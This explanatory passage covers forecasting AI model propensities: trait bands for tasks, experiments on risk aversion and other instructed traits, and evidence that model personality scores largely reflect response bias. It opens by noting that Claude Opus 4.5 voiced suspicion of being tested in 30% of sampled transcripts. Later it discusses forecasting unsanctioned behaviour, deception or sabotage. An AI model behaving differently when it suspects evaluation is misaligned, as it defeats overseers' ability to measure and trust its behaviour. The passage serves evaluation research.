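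In 30% of a sample of its transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 at least suspected aloud that it was in a test or an artificial scenario. Goal conflicts and threats made the Claude 4.5 models somewhat more likely to voice such suspicions. Part of a factor's effect on behaviour could therefore come from making the scenario look artificial, and that part might disappear in real use.

### Describing a trait by the band a task requires

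A trait forecast is bolder than an effect forecast. It describes the model with a number and each task with other numbers, and uses them together to predict what the model will do on that task. The exam-scoring formula behind PromptEval is similar, except that more ability never hurts in an exam, whereas too much of a trait can be as bad as too little.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A model whose trait level θ lies well inside the band will probably succeed. The probability is

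P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and r is half the width of the band. The first factor falls towards zero when the model has too little of the trait, and the second when it has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The steepness a′ equals a + exp(1/r) − 1, where a is a chosen slope, so narrow bands have sharper edges. At either limit the probability is close to one half.

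One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. On a scale where positive numbers mean caution, the band for choosing that option runs from −3 to 1. A model slightly above the band is too cautious and takes the $10, while only a very reckless model, below −3, takes the 1% chance.

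Another of their questions has a researcher choosing between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, and a 75.2% chance of $515. The first option is clearly best, and a very cautious model will still choose it, so the band runs from −1 to 3. With a slope of a = 1, the formula gives these chances of success for two invented models:

| | Fairly reckless model (θ = −2) | Fairly cautious model (θ = 1) |
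|---|---|---|
| Choice with the $30 gamble | 90% | 54% |
| Choice with the $500 grant | 17% | 100% |
| Average, equal numbers of each | 53% | 77% |
| Average, nine gambles to each grant | 82% | 58% |

The cautious model scores higher on an equal mix, and the reckless one scores higher on a mix that is mostly gambles, although neither model's trait has changed. Someone who knew the two trait levels and the bands could have predicted both results. This is the main advantage of predicting traits instead of rates, provided that the trait level stays the same from one task to the next.

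A band also gives information that a single ideal level would not. For example, a task that requires exact neutrality and a task where the trait makes no difference both have a midpoint of zero, but the band is extremely narrow for the first and unlimited for the second.

### Four traits at seven instructed levels

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge). They wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions for each trait and kept them easy, so that a lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 set the bands by following written guidelines. It started at level zero and moved one level at a time in each direction, judging whether a model at that level would still choose the unbiased option more than half the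 time.

The researchers then gave 12 models system prompts for seven trait levels, from −3 to +3, and also tested them without a system prompt. For strong risk aversion, level +2, they told the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value.

The measured levels usually followed the instructed ones. When prompted to be at −3, 0 and +3 for risk aversion, Llama 3.3 70B scored −2.1, 0.0 and +2.2. The correlation between instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 for 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait. It was lower for most models on extraversion. One small Qwen model scored +3.6 for risk aversion when prompted to have a strong preference for risk.

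These results show that the method can detect a tendency when one is present, but not that models have stable tendencies of their own. The prompts practically told each model how to answer, so a model that followed the instructions well would produce a high correlation even if it had no lasting attitude to risk.

### Do the bands help to predict new tasks?

The researchers also tested prediction on six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure these traits, including law school admission questions and civil service exams. For each of 12 models, they trained a program on the model's results from five benchmarks and used it to predict which questions the model would get right on the sixth. One version of the program took as input how much each question demanded of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Another also took the question's bands for three of the traits.

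The score is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding the bands raised the score by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of the 12 models. Chance would rarely produce such a consistent gain, but the gain is small, equivalent to ranking about two more pairs correctly in every 100. When the training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, the gain was 0.0015, small enough to be due to chance.

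The experiment doesn't test everything a forecaster would need. The program received the questions' bands and learned from the model's earlier answers how those bands related to success. It didn't use a trait level measured on one set of questions to predict behaviour on another. It also predicted whether the model answered correctly, so the gain is weak evidence that the same approach would help predict deception or sabotage.

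### Are the trait levels stable?

A trait forecast can leave out the mix of prompts only if the trait level is much the same across them. The researchers' own measurements give reason to doubt this. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.8, which is strongly risk-seeking. When a system prompt told it to have no systematic preference either way, it scored +1.3. The default score wouldn't have predicted the model's behaviour even under this neutral prompt.

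A small standard error doesn't guarantee a meaningful score either. GPT-4o's default risk aversion was −1.34, with a standard error of only 0.02. But the curve's fit was slightly below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the curve hardly described the model's answers.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested stability more directly with questionnaires and risk tasks designed for people. Many personality tests include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent who agrees with both has a *response bias*, a habit of choosing one end of the scale regardless of the question.

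Among about 21,000 people, those who agreed more with the anxious statements agreed less with the calm ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Among 56 language models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. If ρ is this correlation, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response bias is

(1 + ρ) / 2

That gives 84% for the models and 9% for the people. Across five personality traits, the share was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. A tester could therefore make a model look anxious or calm by choosing which statements to include, much as a tester can get a high or low rate by choosing prompts.

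Tasks that required choices instead of self-descriptions had the same problem. A model that always picks option B will look reckless if B is always the gamble. Tests of risk aversion, including ones based on bands, need to put the risky option in each position equally often.

These results don't prove that models lack traits. Most of the 56 models were open and had 70 billion parameters or fewer, and the ten commercial models were less biased on average. Some of the questions also make little sense for a language model, such as whether it likes going to parties. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models have no stable traits or need tests designed for them.

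*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites evidence that instructions can give a model a chosen personality that questionnaires then detect, but also evidence that the scores change with paraphrasing, question order and the earlier conversation. A model that scores as cautious on a questionnaire may therefore stop acting cautiously during a long exchange. The persona account holds that a prompt can also change which character the model is writing as. If so, a single trait level may describe only the default character.

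### What a forecaster can and can't leave out

Each kind of forecast removes some of the choices that a rate requires:

| Forecast | Can leave unnamed | Must still name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | The baseline rate, and the weights if the effect has the same direction on every prompt | The exact change, the behaviour, the set of situations, and how to score a case with no change |
| Size of an effect | The baseline rate, if the effect is constant on the chosen scale | All of the above, the scale, and the weights of anything that alters the effect |
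| Trait level | The mix of future tasks, if the trait is stable | The questions, system prompt and grader that measure the trait, and the rules for setting each task's band |

A usable effect forecast might be that adding a specified goal conflict will raise the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by the next Claude Opus model in at least eight out of ten new environments. The forecaster and a sceptic would have to agree on how to generate the environments and leave out any in which the model misbehaves too rarely to measure an effect. They would not need to estimate how often real users create goal conflicts.

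A usable trait forecast would give the model's trait level before the test and predict its success on new tasks with published bands. To show that the trait was useful, the forecast would have to beat one that used only the model's abilities and its average success on earlier tasks. A member of the institute's team has similarly proposed judging research on propensities by how accurately it predicts behaviour in environments the researchers have held back.

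Neither kind of forecast gives the number of incidents to expect after a release. Suppose a goal conflict multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 1.5 and occurs in 10% of conversations. If the model misbehaves in 2% of conversations without a conflict, the overall rate is about 2.1%. If this baseline is 0.02% instead, the overall rate is about 0.021%. The effect is the same in both cases, but the expected number of incidents differs by a factor of 100. A developer that needs this number still has to measure the baseline over a realistic mix of prompts.
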